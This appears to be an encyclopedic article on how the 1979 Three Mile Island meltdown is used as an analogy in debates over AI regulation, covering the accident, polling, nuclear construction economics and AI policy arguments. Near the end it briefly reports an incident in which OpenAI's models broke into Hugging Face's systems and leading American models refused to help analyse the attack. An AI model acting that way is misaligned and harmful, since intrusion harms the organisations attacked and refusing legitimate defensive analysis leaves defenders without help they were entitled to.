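# The Three Mile Island Analogy in the Debate over AI Regulation

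## The 1979 accident and the two lessons drawn from it

The Three Mile Island analogy compares a future AI accident, serious but well short of catastrophe, with the partial meltdown of the Unit 2 reactor at a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. People who argue about AI regulation draw two opposite lessons from the comparison. Some fear an overreaction, in which a moderate AI accident sets off a backlash that stops a useful industry, and they point to the collapse in orders for new reactors after the meltdown. Others hope a moderate accident would serve as a warning shot, an event in which a technology visibly does limited harm and so reveals a larger danger. They point to the reforms of training and oversight that followed the meltdown, and hope an AI accident would likewise lead to rules that prevent a worse one.

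The Three Mile Island analogy differs from that of a "Chernobyl moment", named after the 1986 disaster in Soviet Ukraine, which means an AI accident that harms people on a mass scale. It also differs from engineering studies of Three Mile Island. The sociologist Charles Perrow used the accident to examine why complex, tightly coupled systems fail, and did not focus on the political response. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) extend this work to AI companies, asking why safety-relevant information inside an organisation fails to reach the people who could act on it.

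### From a stuck valve to a melted core

A reactor of this type has two separate water circuits. Water in the primary circuit runs through the core under pressure and picks up heat. In tall vessels called steam generators, it passes that heat to the secondary circuit, where water boils into steam that drives the turbine. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects nuclear plants, briefly explains what went wrong in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. *Three Mile Island* (Walker, 2004) gives a much fuller account. The NRC sponsored this history but left the conclusions to Walker.

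The accident began at about 4 a.m., when a set of pumps in the secondary circuit stopped for reasons nobody has established. The turbine shut down, as designed, and within eight seconds so did the reactor. Backup pumps started, but two valves that should have been open were closed, so the water did not reach the steam generators. Meanwhile, pressure had risen in the primary circuit, and a relief valve had opened to lower it. The valve should have closed ten seconds later, but it stuck open, and cooling water began to pour out of the reactor. Fission had stopped by then, but used fuel keeps giving off heat and needs water to cool it.

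A stuck valve did not have to lead to disaster. The same thing had happened in 1977 at another plant, Davis-Besse, where an operator noticed and blocked the leak. At Three Mile Island nobody did so for more than two hours, and the design of the control room explains much of the delay. The valve's indicator light showed only whether current was flowing to open it. When the current was off, the light went dark, and the operators assumed the valve was closed. They could have discovered their mistake from a pressure gauge on the tank catching the lost water, but the gauge was behind a seven-foot bank of panels. In front of them, more than a hundred alarm lights were flashing, with nothing to distinguish the vital ones from the trivial.

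No instrument measured the water level in the core. Operators inferred it from the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the primary circuit, assuming that a high level there meant the core was covered. But the open valve was on top of the pressurizer, so escaping water filled the tank on its way out, and the level rose while the core was losing water. Operators had learned in training to fear a completely full pressurizer, because they would then lose control of the pressure, but they had not been prepared for a high level combined with low pressure.

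So the operators took steps that would have been reasonable in a different accident. About two minutes in, emergency pumps had started automatically and were adding roughly a thousand gallons a minute, enough to replace what was escaping. About two and a half minutes later, the shift foreman had one pump shut off and the other throttled back. After another hour, the large pumps that circulated coolant through the core began to shake violently, and by 5:41 a.m. the operators had turned off all four. The water level dropped below the top of the fuel. At 6:22 a.m. a supervisor who had just come on shift worked out that the relief valve was probably open and had a backup valve closed. By then about 32,000 gallons had escaped, over a third of the primary circuit's water. About half the core melted. Walker concludes that closing the valve, leaving the emergency pumps alone, or keeping the circulation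 pumps running in the first hundred minutes would have prevented the meltdown.

### Five days of conflicting statements

Nobody outside the plant knew this on the first day, and hardly anybody inside did. Metropolitan Edison, the utility that ran the plant, announced a malfunction that would put the reactor out of service for about a week, then added that it had recorded no "significant levels" of radiation. Pennsylvania's lieutenant governor told reporters that everything was under control and that nobody had detected any increase in radiation. The state's nuclear engineer then said that radioactive iodine had been found in a town across the river. That report was false, but within hours state teams measured slightly raised radiation as far away as Harrisburg. On Thursday an NRC inspector told a press conference that "the danger is over for people off site". That evening a sample of reactor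 coolant indicated much heavier damage than the agency had assumed.

Friday was the worst day, largely because two radiation figures happened to match. Operators vented radioactive gas, and a helicopter measured 1,200 millirems an hour directly above the plant's exhaust stack. (A millirem is a unit of radiation dose; a chest X-ray delivers about six.) An official at NRC headquarters had just estimated, from a mistaken report about a different release, that the dose at ground level by the plant's gate might be 1,200 millirems an hour. Senior staff took the helicopter reading as confirmation of the estimate and, without checking with their own people at the site, advised the state to evacuate. The actual reading at the site boundary was 14 millirems an hour.

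Governor Richard Thornburgh declined to evacuate thousands of people on the word of an official he had never heard of. The NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, could not help him much, and told colleagues that he and Thornburgh were "like a couple of blind men staggering around making decisions". At 12:30 p.m. Thornburgh advised only pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave, and about 3,500 of them did. Many more people left without being advised to, and approximately 144,000 residents within fifteen miles left home at some point in the crisis.

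The damaged fuel had produced hydrogen, which collected in a bubble at the top of the reactor vessel. Hendrie then began to worry that enough oxygen might build up beside it for the mixture to burn or explode. On Saturday evening the Associated Press quoted an unnamed NRC source who thought the bubble could reach a critical point within two days. About 42,000 people left that night and on Sunday. By Sunday afternoon the experts had agreed that there was no free oxygen in the vessel and that the bubble could not ignite. One industry engineer complained that the NRC had fallen short of "sophomore-level nuclear engineering". Thornburgh withdrew the evacuation advice on 9 April.

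### The dose and its effects

Most of the radioactive material stayed inside the containment building. The release was mainly gas that leaked from an auxiliary building next door. The NRC puts the average dose to the roughly two million people around the plant at about 1 millirem, compared with a natural background of 100 to 125 millirems a year in the area. The maximum possible dose to a person at the site boundary was under 100 millirems.

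Federal scientists estimated in May 1979 that doses this low posed "minimal risks" of additional health effects. Whole-body scans of 721 people who lived near the plant found no above-normal radiation that could have come from the accident. The NRC has a stake in the question, but it can cite investigations by Columbia University and the University of Pittsburgh that also found negligible effects on physical health. The U.S. Department of Energy (2022) states that the accident caused no injuries or deaths. The exact dose is somewhat uncertain because one stack monitor went off its scale and, according to some observers at the time, there were too few instruments around the plant in the first hours. A large dose is unlikely, however, given how little radioactivity later turned up in milk, food and people.

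### Why so little harm caused so much alarm

*The China Syndrome*, a thriller starring Jane Fonda, opened in more than six hundred cinemas on 16 March, twelve days before the accident. In the film, a television reporter witnesses a near-meltdown at a Californian plant, the utility passes it off as a routine malfunction, and a physicist warns that a real meltdown could make an area the size of Pennsylvania uninhabitable. The film prepared viewers for the news that followed. Many Americans who heard the reports of a hydrogen bubble at Three Mile Island also misunderstood what a reactor could do. In a Harris poll that April, 66 percent believed that a failing plant could cause a "massive nuclear explosion", up from 39 percent four years earlier.

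Reason's *We Need More Three Mile Islands*, an essay sympathetic to the industry, blames the damage on poor emergency planning, clumsy public relations and overheated media, followed by a "fearmongering campaign" from activists. The planning and public relations were certainly bad, but the evidence against the media is weaker. Walker finds the first day's coverage generally restrained, except in a couple of New York tabloids. The tone changed on Friday, when some four hundred reporters were there and Walter Cronkite of CBS told 16 million viewers that "the world has never known a day quite like today". But by then NRC officials had confirmed to the press that a meltdown was possible. Much of the frightening news came from the regulator, and some of it was right. In private, the agency's engineers were at least as worried as the broadcasters. One division director told the commissioners on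 Friday that nobody had ever analysed the kind of failures occurring inside the core, and that people ought to be moving out.

Officials and the public also distrusted the utility. State officials stopped relying on Metropolitan Edison after one bad-tempered meeting on the first afternoon. In a survey of 1,500 households that summer, 60 percent called the company's public statements "totally useless" and 11 percent found them useful, while 57 percent found the governor's information useful. Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, a review of more than forty polls taken up to January 1980, reports that majorities nationwide consistently thought the company had hidden the danger, while only one person in four accused the press of greatly exaggerating it. Walker notes that the company's press office knew very little about the state of the reactor, so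 ignorance probably explains more of its early statements than deceit. Local residents would have had difficulty telling the two apart, particularly if they had just seen the film.

The alarm was plainly out of proportion to the harm done, but much less so given what the people in charge could not rule out at the time. Half the core had melted, and for several days nobody could promise that the rest would stay where it was. *Resources* reported the same division in the polls. Some people took comfort because nobody was hurt and the emergency systems had worked, while others thought that only luck had prevented a catastrophe. The two uses of the analogy reflect that disagreement.

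### What the polls recorded

The usual summary of American opinion comes from a review of three decades of polls that the sociologists Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap published in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 1994. Before the accident, about 60 percent of the public favoured building more nuclear plants and about 30 percent opposed it. Just afterwards, support and opposition were each at about 45 percent. By 1984, nearly two-thirds were opposed.

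That makes a clean story, and the individual polls complicate it.

| Poll and question | Before the accident | April 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times–CBS: build more plants? | 69% for, 21% against (July 1977) | 46% for, 41% against |
| Harris: build more plants? | 57% for, 31% against (October 1978) | 52% for, 42% against |
| New York Times–CBS: a plant in your community? | 55% for, 33% against (July 1977) | 38% for, 56% against |
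| Harris: a plant in your community? | 35% for, 56% against (October 1978) | no comparable Harris figure |

The New York Times–CBS figures suggest a collapse, but their baseline was almost two years old. Harris had already found 56 percent opposed to a local plant in October 1978, five months before the accident, and the Times–CBS poll found the same share after it. The accident therefore cannot have caused most of that change. Views of reactor safety also changed little, with the share who told Harris that nuclear plants were "not so safe" rising by two points.

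Support for new plants did fall, but then partly recovered. In the Harris series that Resources followed, supporters' lead over opponents shrank from 26 points to one soon after the accident, then recovered to 19 by August. It disappeared in the autumn, when a presidential commission published its report on the accident, and stood at 12 in January 1980. The largest antinuclear rally the United States had yet seen drew at least 65,000 people to Washington on 6 May 1979. Yet only 15 to 20 percent of the public in any of the polls wanted to shut every plant and build no more.

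Sources disagree about when a majority turned against new plants. HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, a history based on the Roper Center's polling archive, finds the first majority, 62 percent, only after Chernobyl in 1986, which conflicts with the 1984 figure. *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, a later essay by Rosa, also describes a public that was ambivalent after Three Mile Island and firmly opposed only after Chernobyl. The gap may come from differences in the questions asked, since Resources found that opposition could move by 40 points depending on how much assurance of safety a question offered. On either date, a lasting national majority against new plants took at least five years to form after Three Mile Island, and on the later date it formed only after a far deadlier accident in another country.

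## Did the accident stop US nuclear construction?

Using Three Mile Island as a warning against overreaction assumes that the accident stopped the United States from building reactors. New orders had almost stopped by 1975, so the accident cannot have ended them. It did add cost and delay to reactors already under construction, and it probably helped persuade utilities to abandon some of them. It is much harder to establish whether utilities would have resumed ordering reactors in the late 1980s or 1990s without the accident, and the largest estimates of the damage depend on the answer.

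### Orders dried up from 1974

Davis (2019), in *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, a history for the American Nuclear Society, concludes that the events of 1974 ended the American reactor build-out, not Three Mile Island. A reactor order was a utility's contract to buy a reactor, which it could cancel before or during construction. Orders peaked in 1973, then fell suddenly. Davis quotes the last industry survey from the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, which found that by the end of September 1974 utilities had deferred 70 reactors already on order and cancelled nine. The commission blamed inflation, which made it hard for utilities to raise capital, and an unexpected drop in demand for electricity. Utilities announced four new units in 1975, three in 1976, four in 1977 and two in 1978. Over 1975 and 1976 they cancelled more reactors than they ordered.

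In *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a study for Congress, the US Office of Technology Assessment (1984) counted 13 reactor orders since 1975, all of which utilities had cancelled or indefinitely deferred. No utility finished a reactor ordered after 1973. Some of these cancellations came after the accident, which may have ended a few projects that were still active. But in 1974 the country had 221 reactors operating, under construction, on order or announced, and 13 orders in four years could not have sustained an industry of that size.

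The best-known version of this argument comes from the energy researchers Jonathan Koomey and Nathan Hultman, who made it in a 2011 post, *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, and again in a 2013 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Their main evidence is that 40 percent of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident.

The Office of Technology Assessment counted over 100 nuclear units cancelled between 1972 and 1983, expected 11 more cancellations, and thought another five might follow, for a total of about 120. Forty percent of these, or 48, came before the accident, so the accident could have caused at most 72. The true number is lower unless every utility that cancelled a reactor after March 1979 would otherwise have gone ahead with it.

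The ceiling leaves out orders that utilities never placed, and it gives a reactor that existed only on paper the same weight as a half-built one. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, a Northwestern University working paper (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024), counts 32 reactors that utilities cancelled during construction between 1980 and 1984, compared with three before the accident. Before the accident, then, utilities had mostly cancelled reactors they had not started building. By 1983 they had spent almost $10 billion, in 1982 dollars, on cancelled projects at 26 sites.

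That change is real, although the 40 percent figure doesn't show it. But the change alone doesn't show that the accident was responsible, because the reactors ordered in the rush of the early 1970s were reaching the expensive stage of construction at about the time interest rates became ruinous.

### Why utilities wanted fewer reactors

From about 1960 to the early 1970s, American demand for electricity grew by roughly 7 percent a year. After the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, it grew by about 3 percent. At 7 percent, demand doubles in about ten years, but at 3 percent it takes more than twenty, which matters a great deal when planning a plant that takes eight years or more to build. Most utilities had forecast demand by extending the old trend, without allowing for economic growth or for customers' response to higher prices. A spokesman for the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, said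 that they "suddenly found that they were overcommitted".

The surplus is visible in reserve margins, the capacity utilities have beyond peak demand as a percentage of that peak. Utilities usually aim for 15 to 20 percent. Koomey and Hultman calculate that the national margin jumped to 27 percent in 1974 and 35 percent in 1975, then stayed between 30 and 41 percent through 1984. By those figures, the country had little need for new power stations of any kind when the accident happened, or for years afterwards.

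Utilities also had trouble financing new plants. Interest rates neared 20 percent between 1979 and 1981, which made it expensive to carry debt on a plant that would earn nothing until it was finished. Almost 80 percent of utilities had held one of the top two credit ratings at the start of the decade, but fewer than a quarter did by 1981. By then their shares sold on average for 70 percent of book value, so issuing new stock to pay for a reactor diluted the value of the existing stock.

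Koomey and Hultman also give weight to the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978, which opened power generation to independent companies. Utilities had been able to expect their customers to cover cost overruns, but in a competitive market investors bear that risk, and few wanted to bear it for a reactor. Competition explains the later lack of orders well, but it cannot explain much of the collapse in the 1970s. Non-utility generation was still falling in 1979, at 71 billion kilowatt-hours, and did not reach almost 400 billion until 1995.

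Coal plants provide a rough check on these explanations, because they depended on the same customers and lenders but had no meltdown. Utilities cancelled fewer than half as many coal units as nuclear units. In 1982 they still planned to complete about 43 gigawatts of coal capacity between 1988 and 1991, compared with 11 gigawatts of nuclear, much of which the Office of Technology Assessment expected them to cancel. (A large reactor supplies a little over one gigawatt.) Weak demand and high interest rates therefore explain why utilities built less, but not why they turned against reactors in particular. Part of the reason was that reactors had become much more expensive, and there is a stronger case that the accident contributed to that.

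### Reactors under construction in 1979

When the Unit 2 core melted, 94 other American reactors were under construction. Utilities eventually completed 52 and cancelled 42. The accident led the NRC to impose new safety requirements, and plants with pipes and cables already installed had to redo finished work to meet some of them.

Within about a year of the accident, the energy analyst Charles Komanoff wrote a chapter describing the likely changes, which appeared in his book *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981). Koomey and Hultman doubt that the accident was the main cause of the industry's decline, but they agree that the changes were substantial and that his predictions proved largely correct.

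The harder task is to separate those changes from a rise in costs that was already under way. The Office of Technology Assessment used Komanoff's figures to compare plants by date of completion, in 1982 dollars and without interest:

| Completed | Cost per kilowatt of capacity |
|---|---|
| 1971 | about $430 |
| 1978 | $1,020 |
| 1983–87 (utilities' estimates) | median $1,725, range $840 to $3,540 |

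Costs therefore rose by a factor of 2.4 in the seven years before the accident and by about 1.7 in a similar period after it. The later figure is probably too low, because utilities tended to underestimate the cost of unfinished plants and the sample left out most reactors of the Washington Public Power Supply System, whose building programme ended in a huge bond default. Even so, 1979 does not stand out in these numbers as the year when reactors became expensive.

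Many of the causes also predated the accident. By the mid-1970s, builders were paying two to three times the ordinary price for structural steel, almost entirely because of quality-control procedures. Earthquake rules led them to use shock absorbers that cost thousands of dollars instead of simple pipe supports that cost a few hundred. The labour needed on site rose from 3.5 hours per kilowatt for a plant started in 1967 to 21.6 for those due in 1982–85. Management also mattered. Costs differed fourfold between the cheapest and most expensive plants in the table's last row, although both had the same federal regulator, and utilities that had built reactors before did noticeably better.

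Construction times give better evidence that the accident had an effect. A study for the Electric Power Research Institute grouped reactors by the date of their construction permits. For permits issued from 1966 to 1971, construction time rose from about 60 months to 80. It averaged 120 months for permits from 1971 to 1974, then fell to about 100 for permits from 1975 to 1977.

Koomey and Hultman found a similar hump in their data, with the longest minimum construction times for reactors begun in 1974. They suggest that these plants were far enough along in 1979 for new rules to disrupt them, while builders of later plants could change the drawings before pouring concrete. That is plausible, and they call the pattern suggestive rather than conclusive. Builders of the 1974 plants also had to deal with a court decision on the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland and new rules after a serious fire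 at Browns Ferry in Alabama.

Some utilities deliberately slowed construction because they no longer needed the power. But among reactors with permits from 1971 to 1974, those without a long deliberate delay took only about ten months less to build than those with one. Koomey and Hultman rank weak demand among the most important causes of long construction times. That looks too strong on this evidence, although the study could identify only the delays that utilities had made public.

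Delay alone raised real costs only modestly. In one example from the Office of Technology Assessment, general inflation is 7 percent a year, the price of nuclear components rises by 9 percent a year, and the utility borrows at 12 percent. Taking twelve years to build the plant instead of eight then adds about 14 percent to its cost after inflation. Before adjusting for inflation, the cost rises by about half, and this was the figure that mattered to a utility trying to raise cash. Extra materials, redesign and rework increased real costs more, and the accident was one of several causes of these.

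Koomey and Hultman point out that reactors also became more expensive and slower to build in France, Germany and Britain, where no comparable accident had happened, and they cite Arnulf Grubler's study of French costs. This is limited evidence, because French regulators could also learn from Three Mile Island, so France does not show exactly what would have happened without the accident.

*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compared 349 reactors in seven countries and found much milder cost increases in many of those countries than in the United States. American conditions made the rise unusually steep, but a comparison of national cost trends cannot show whether the cause was the accident, the courts, or dozens of separate utilities each learning to build reactors for themselves.

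### The reactors that nobody ordered

Poberejsky and Gex make the boldest attempt to estimate how many reactors the accident prevented. They use synthetic control, which represents a United States without the accident as a weighted average of other countries. They choose the weights so that the average number of reactors follows the American number as closely as possible up to 1979. They then treat the gap between the two after 1979 as the effect of the accident.

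| Year | Actual US reactors | Synthetic US reactors |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 78 | 49 |
| 1980 | 119 | 116 |
| 1990 | 114 | 199 |
| 2000 | 105 | 225 |
| 2020 | 96 | 284 |

By 2020 the gap is 188 reactors, which Poberejsky and Gex round to 200. They conclude that the American fleet would have been about three times its present size.

The table's first two rows cast doubt on that conclusion. Between 1970 and 1980, the real United States added 41 reactors and the synthetic one added 67. American growth was already well behind that of the comparison countries before the accident could have had much effect, so a large part of the later gap may be a continuation of the earlier one.

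The choice of comparison countries also raises the estimate. Poberejsky and Gex leave out Belgium, Spain and Sweden because these countries curtailed construction too, and would "contaminate the control". Leaving them out makes sense if they cut back because of Three Mile Island, but if they did so because electricity demand had slowed or reactors cost too much, it removes the cases that show what happened to nuclear power without a domestic accident. Poberejsky and Gex then compare the United States with countries that kept building, notably France, Japan and the Soviet Union, where governments had far more control over what was built.

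Poberejsky and Gex reply that a slump in demand cannot be responsible, since 94 reactors were under construction in 1979 and many later received operating licences. But utilities had ordered all 52 of the completed reactors in 1973 or earlier, so the completions are evidence of demand before the slump.

They also rely on construction permits. The NRC issued about 11 a year from the mid-1960s through the 1970s, then none from 1980 until 2012, when it granted combined construction and operating licences for the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The gap may have worked as a moratorium for applications already on file in 1979, but it is weak evidence of one for later reactors, because the NRC could not approve reactors that nobody had asked to build. The NRC is now issuing permits again, and its *NRC Issues First Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years* (2026) announces the third that year for an advanced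 reactor.

The working paper also estimates that, without the accident, nuclear power would supply about 94 percent of American electricity and would have prevented about 2.3 million premature deaths from air pollution. These figures deserve little weight. They assume 200 more reactors and also that reactors would be about three times as powerful. The second assumption is based on a collapse in patents for obtaining energy from radioactive sources, but patents for reactors and for nuclear power plants belong to separate categories, and neither had a comparable collapse.

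Commentators also often cite a 72 percent fall in worldwide reactor construction after the accident. The fall does not show that the accident caused it, since American orders had collapsed five years before the accident and construction follows orders with a lag. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the estimate of 200 missing reactors. That estimate uses France and Japan to represent a United States without an accident, which works only if the accident did not cut construction there too. Poberejsky and Gex maintain that other countries mostly carried on as before, but in that case the accident's worldwide effect must have been much smaller than 72 percent.

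The accident probably prevented very few reactor orders before the late 1980s. Utilities had more capacity than they needed, and the Office of Technology Assessment thought in 1984 that most of them could, with some effort, avoid building large plants until the late 1990s if demand kept growing at its recent rate. By the time they needed new plants, they could buy power from independent producers, and Chernobyl had happened.

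The accident could still have mattered in those years. It had damaged the industry's credibility, a harm that Koomey and Hultman count separately from the cost of the rules, and it had left utilities with recent memories of half-built plants and large losses. Nobody has found a convincing way to measure these effects. The evidence supports a smaller claim than the usual one: the accident weakened an already declining industry and did the most harm where utilities had already spent heavily.

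### Unit 1

The plant's other reactor, Unit 1, was undamaged, and its owner restarted it in 1985 after six years of technical problems, lawsuits and local opposition. The reactor then ran for another 34 years, supplying electricity to more than 800,000 homes.

Unit 1 closed on 20 September 2019, although its licence was valid until 2034, for reasons that had little to do with the 1979 accident. Pell, Hearty and Allard (2022), in *Why did the Three Mile Island Unit 1 reactor close?*, trace the closure mainly to cheap natural gas from fracking in Pennsylvania. The regional grid operator buys future capacity at auction, and from 2014 onwards Unit 1's price was too high to win a place. Pennsylvania subsidised wind and solar power but not nuclear, and a bill to include nuclear never reached a vote in either chamber.

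Electricity demand has since come back, much of it from data centres. In 2024 the owner, Constellation Energy, announced that it would spend $1.6 billion to restart the reactor and sell the power to Microsoft for 20 years. The plant is now called the Crane Clean Energy Center. The federal government has lent the project $1 billion, as McDermott (2026) reports in *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand*. No commercial reactor is known to have generated power again after its owner began decommissioning it. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists argues that the owners of the plants now being revived are not spending enough on safety.

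In June 2026, federal energy regulators let Constellation transfer 760 megawatts of grid connection rights to the project from a plant in Philadelphia (World Nuclear News, *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project*, 2026). In September, the NRC concluded that a restart would have no significant environmental impact. Constellation had also asked the agency for an exemption and three licence amendments that would let the reactor run until 2034. The company told World Nuclear News that it was ahead of schedule to return 835 megawatts to the grid in 2027 (*NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart*, 2026).

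## The fear that a limited accident would freeze AI

People who fear an overreaction to an AI accident are predicting a chain of events. An AI system does limited harm, and the public becomes more afraid than the harm warrants. Governments then impose rules whose burdens outweigh their safety benefits, development halts, and everyone loses the benefits AI would have brought. Each step needs its own support, because an accident could frighten the public without stopping the industry, or stop it for only a few weeks.

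The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sets out most of this chain in *The United States Must Avoid AI’s Chernobyl Moment* (2025). The commentary blames Three Mile Island and Chernobyl for derailing nuclear power, and warns that a single AI disaster could turn the public against the technology. It cites the 72 percent fall in reactor construction as evidence, but that figure is a poor measure of the 1979 accident's effect.

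Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, has the same fear, but his precedent is the *Hindenburg*, the German airship that burned in New Jersey in 1937, killing 36 people. Tangermann's *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event* quotes him as saying the disaster made airships "a dead technology". AInauten's *Race for AI is making Hindenburg-style disaster 'a real risk'* gives two of his scenarios, a deadly software update for self-driving cars and an AI hack. In The Guardian's *Warning AI race to market raises risk of Hindenburg-style disaster* (2026), Wooldridge blames commercial pressure to release products before anyone has tested them properly. The airship precedent has much the same weakness as the nuclear one. Aeroplanes were about to take over the Atlantic passenger trade, so airships had poor prospects even without the fire.

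### What each step needs

The analogy works only if the harm is small, because otherwise strict rules afterwards would not be an overreaction. If AI helped someone make a biological weapon that killed thousands, very restrictive rules might be reasonable. Yet the full CNAS text, published on the website Just Security, gives bioweapons as one of its main examples. A bioweapon attack would be much closer to Chernobyl than to Three Mile Island. Wooldridge's example of a faulty car update fits the analogy better.

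Public alarm seems likely. Gruber (2026) quotes an essay by Jim Prosser, who argues that disasters killed nuclear power, but that the industry had talked over the public for two decades and lacked its trust when they came. AI companies may be in a similar position. *What the AI Industry Could Learn from the Three Mile Island Meltdown* (Lango, 2026), an investment newsletter, cites a Heatmap News survey on whether people would accept a data centre near their home. In one year, net support fell from +14 to −43 points among Republicans and from −8 to −75 among Democrats.

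Those answers are about local data centres, which people can oppose without fearing an AI accident. Harris likewise found a majority against a local nuclear plant five months before the meltdown. People might therefore blame an accident for opposition that already existed.

The alarm must also spread from one product to the whole industry. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the public would have a company to blame for an accident at an AI lab, whereas a pandemic looks like a natural event. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, describes the largest AI firms as "hostages of one another", since one firm's recklessness can push the rest to follow. But AI has many more uses than a reactor, so people could easily turn against driverless cars after a fatal failure and go on using chatbots.

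The rules cost more than they are worth only if regulators keep adding to them after the safety gains have become small. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks this happened to nuclear power. His *Should GPT exist?* (2023) describes a system in which a reactor cheap enough to compete was considered, for that very reason, not yet safe enough. The rework at half-built plants after 1979 gives this some support, although costs had already been rising steeply for years. An equivalent for AI would be rules that kept changing, so that companies had to redo finished work repeatedly.

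Finally, the lost benefits have to outweigh the harm the rules prevent. CNAS expects that a stalled AI industry would delay medicines, slow growth and put China ahead. For nuclear power, Poberejsky and Gex put the loss at 55 billion tons of avoidable carbon dioxide and $14 trillion in health costs, but these totals, like their other estimates, depend on a doubtful count of reactors that were never built. The loss was still real, because utilities burned coal instead, and coal smoke kills people. If a government halts an AI model, most users will go back to an older model or do the work themselves, which is slower but will rarely kill anyone. The case for large losses therefore depends mainly on benefits that only better AI could deliver soon, such as new drugs.

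### Rules early, or no rules at all

CNAS concludes that the government should act before an accident. It wants the government to keep technical experts on staff, test the most advanced models, and set up a central system for reporting AI incidents, so that officials can write narrow rules for known problems. It also wants companies and agencies to agree in advance who does what in a crisis. Regulators could start by holding AI components to the certification standards that already apply to medical devices and aviation software. On this view, modest regulation protects the industry by making both an accident and a backlash less likely.

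Others use nuclear power to argue against regulating AI as a technology at all, and most of them don't mention an accident. The best known, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, said in a 2023 talk that the ideas used to regulate nuclear power would be fatal to AI, as reported in Benzinga's *Marc Andreessen Thinks Repeating This Nuclear Power Mistake Will Be Catastrophic*. In a manifesto that year, quoted in Techdirt's *New Year’s Message* (2023), he called the precautionary principle an enemy and claimed that its inventors meant it to stop civilian nuclear power. (The principle is roughly that people should hold back a new technology until they have good evidence that it is safe.) *America Needs More Techno-Optimism* (2024), an interview published by Andreessen's firm a16z, proposes regulating uses of AI, such as drug design, under existing law and leaving the underlying technology alone.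 In June 2026, Andreessen still held that many of the biggest barriers to progress were institutional (Andreessen and Girishankar, *Beyond P(doom)*, 2026).

From the New World's *The Enemies of Progress* goes further and claims the NRC "unilaterally banned" new nuclear plants for 50 years. That is wrong, since the NRC licensed dozens of reactors after 1979 and could not approve new ones that nobody ordered. Andreessen's version also has a problem with dates, because the NRC opened in January 1975 and cannot have caused the collapse in orders in 1974, although its predecessor's rules had already raised costs.

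These two arguments sound alike but lead to opposite policies. If an accident turned the country against reactors, AI companies and governments should work hard to prevent an AI accident, and some regulation would help. If rules and activists hurt nuclear power without being prompted by an accident, preventing accidents would do little for AI, and the safest course would be to have few rules. There is little evidence that either argument fully explains nuclear power's decline, since slow growth in electricity demand and expensive credit did so much of the harm.

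Even people who think the United States overregulated nuclear power can reject the wider lesson. Slow Boring's *The techno optimists fallacy* accepts that activists in the 1970s made reactors uneconomic, but objects to techno-optimists who generalise from this to all technology. A more basic objection is that "regulation killed nuclear, so don't do it to AI" is a misleading shorthand. If AI repeated the history of nuclear power, changing rules would interrupt training runs halfway, AI would become too expensive to compete with human workers, and specialists would leave, so repealing the rules would no longer revive the industry. Few people who use the slogan defend that sequence. Slow vaccine approval might be a better example for them, because it shows rules delaying a useful product without a whole industry losing its skills.

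### How AI differs from reactors

Time is probably the most important difference. Reactors took so long to build that the rules could change when they were half-finished. AI companies release new models far more often and can add a safeguard to a finished one.

Investment in AI is also easier to repurpose, because a data centre can run a different model or another company's software, whereas a half-built reactor is useless for anything else. Data centres are still the part of the AI industry most like a nuclear plant, because they are expensive, fixed in one place, and dependent on local consent and a grid connection. A long halt could ruin a firm that had borrowed heavily to build one.

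Every reactor needed a federal licence for its site, whereas data centres mostly face state and local rules. Lango reports that about 90 percent of the data centres under construction are in nine states. Of those nine, only Texas had a statewide freeze by September 2026, and under it the governor ordered an audit of every project waiting for a grid connection. Virginia had added a tax on electricity use, Arizona had frozen qualification for its tax incentives through the end of 2029, and more than a dozen Ohio municipalities had temporary pauses. Lango calls this "a patchwork, not a wall", because builders can move to another state as long as the federal government supports them.

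Demand also makes a freeze less likely. Utilities dropped reactors partly because they had too much capacity, while AI companies have customers waiting for better models. An accident could reduce that demand, but the drop would have to be very large to put AI companies in a position like that of the utilities in 1979.

Foreign competition makes a complete halt harder still. An American company can download a Chinese AI model and run it on its own machines, whereas a household in Pennsylvania could not switch to power from a French reactor. *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that the software platform Hugging Face did this in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into its systems and leading American models refused to help analyse the attack. A freeze in the United States would move some AI development and use abroad. CNAS worries about the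 harm this would do to the country imposing the freeze, but the prospect of that harm also gives governments a reason to avoid one.

A trained model is a file, and once a developer publishes it, nobody can recall all the copies. But if a model stays on a company's own servers, the company can switch it off for everyone within hours. Governments may therefore find it easiest to stop the models that developers control most. Robert Trager of the University of Oxford told Kahn and Forlini that governments were likely to restrict open models too, and would then have to do more to defend organisations from cyberattack.

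Together, these differences make a decades-long worldwide halt very unlikely after a moderate accident. A shorter halt to one company's models, or a delay to new releases in one country, is much more plausible.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) offers a general reply to such objections. It reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI, and finds that many of them do not depend on the two technologies being closely alike. They borrow concepts, look for mistakes to avoid, or use old proposals to widen the range of policies under discussion. Finding that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful.

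That is a good defence of studying Three Mile Island, but a weaker defence of predicting that AI will stall as reactors did. A forecast does depend on similar causes being at work, and Hatz acknowledges that history supplies no direct counterfactuals and often only a single case. The review's works on domestic safety rules mostly treat nuclear regulation as something to adapt for AI, which is awkward for opponents of regulation. One of their recommendations is that developers should have to show that certain risks are below a set threshold, as nuclear operators do.

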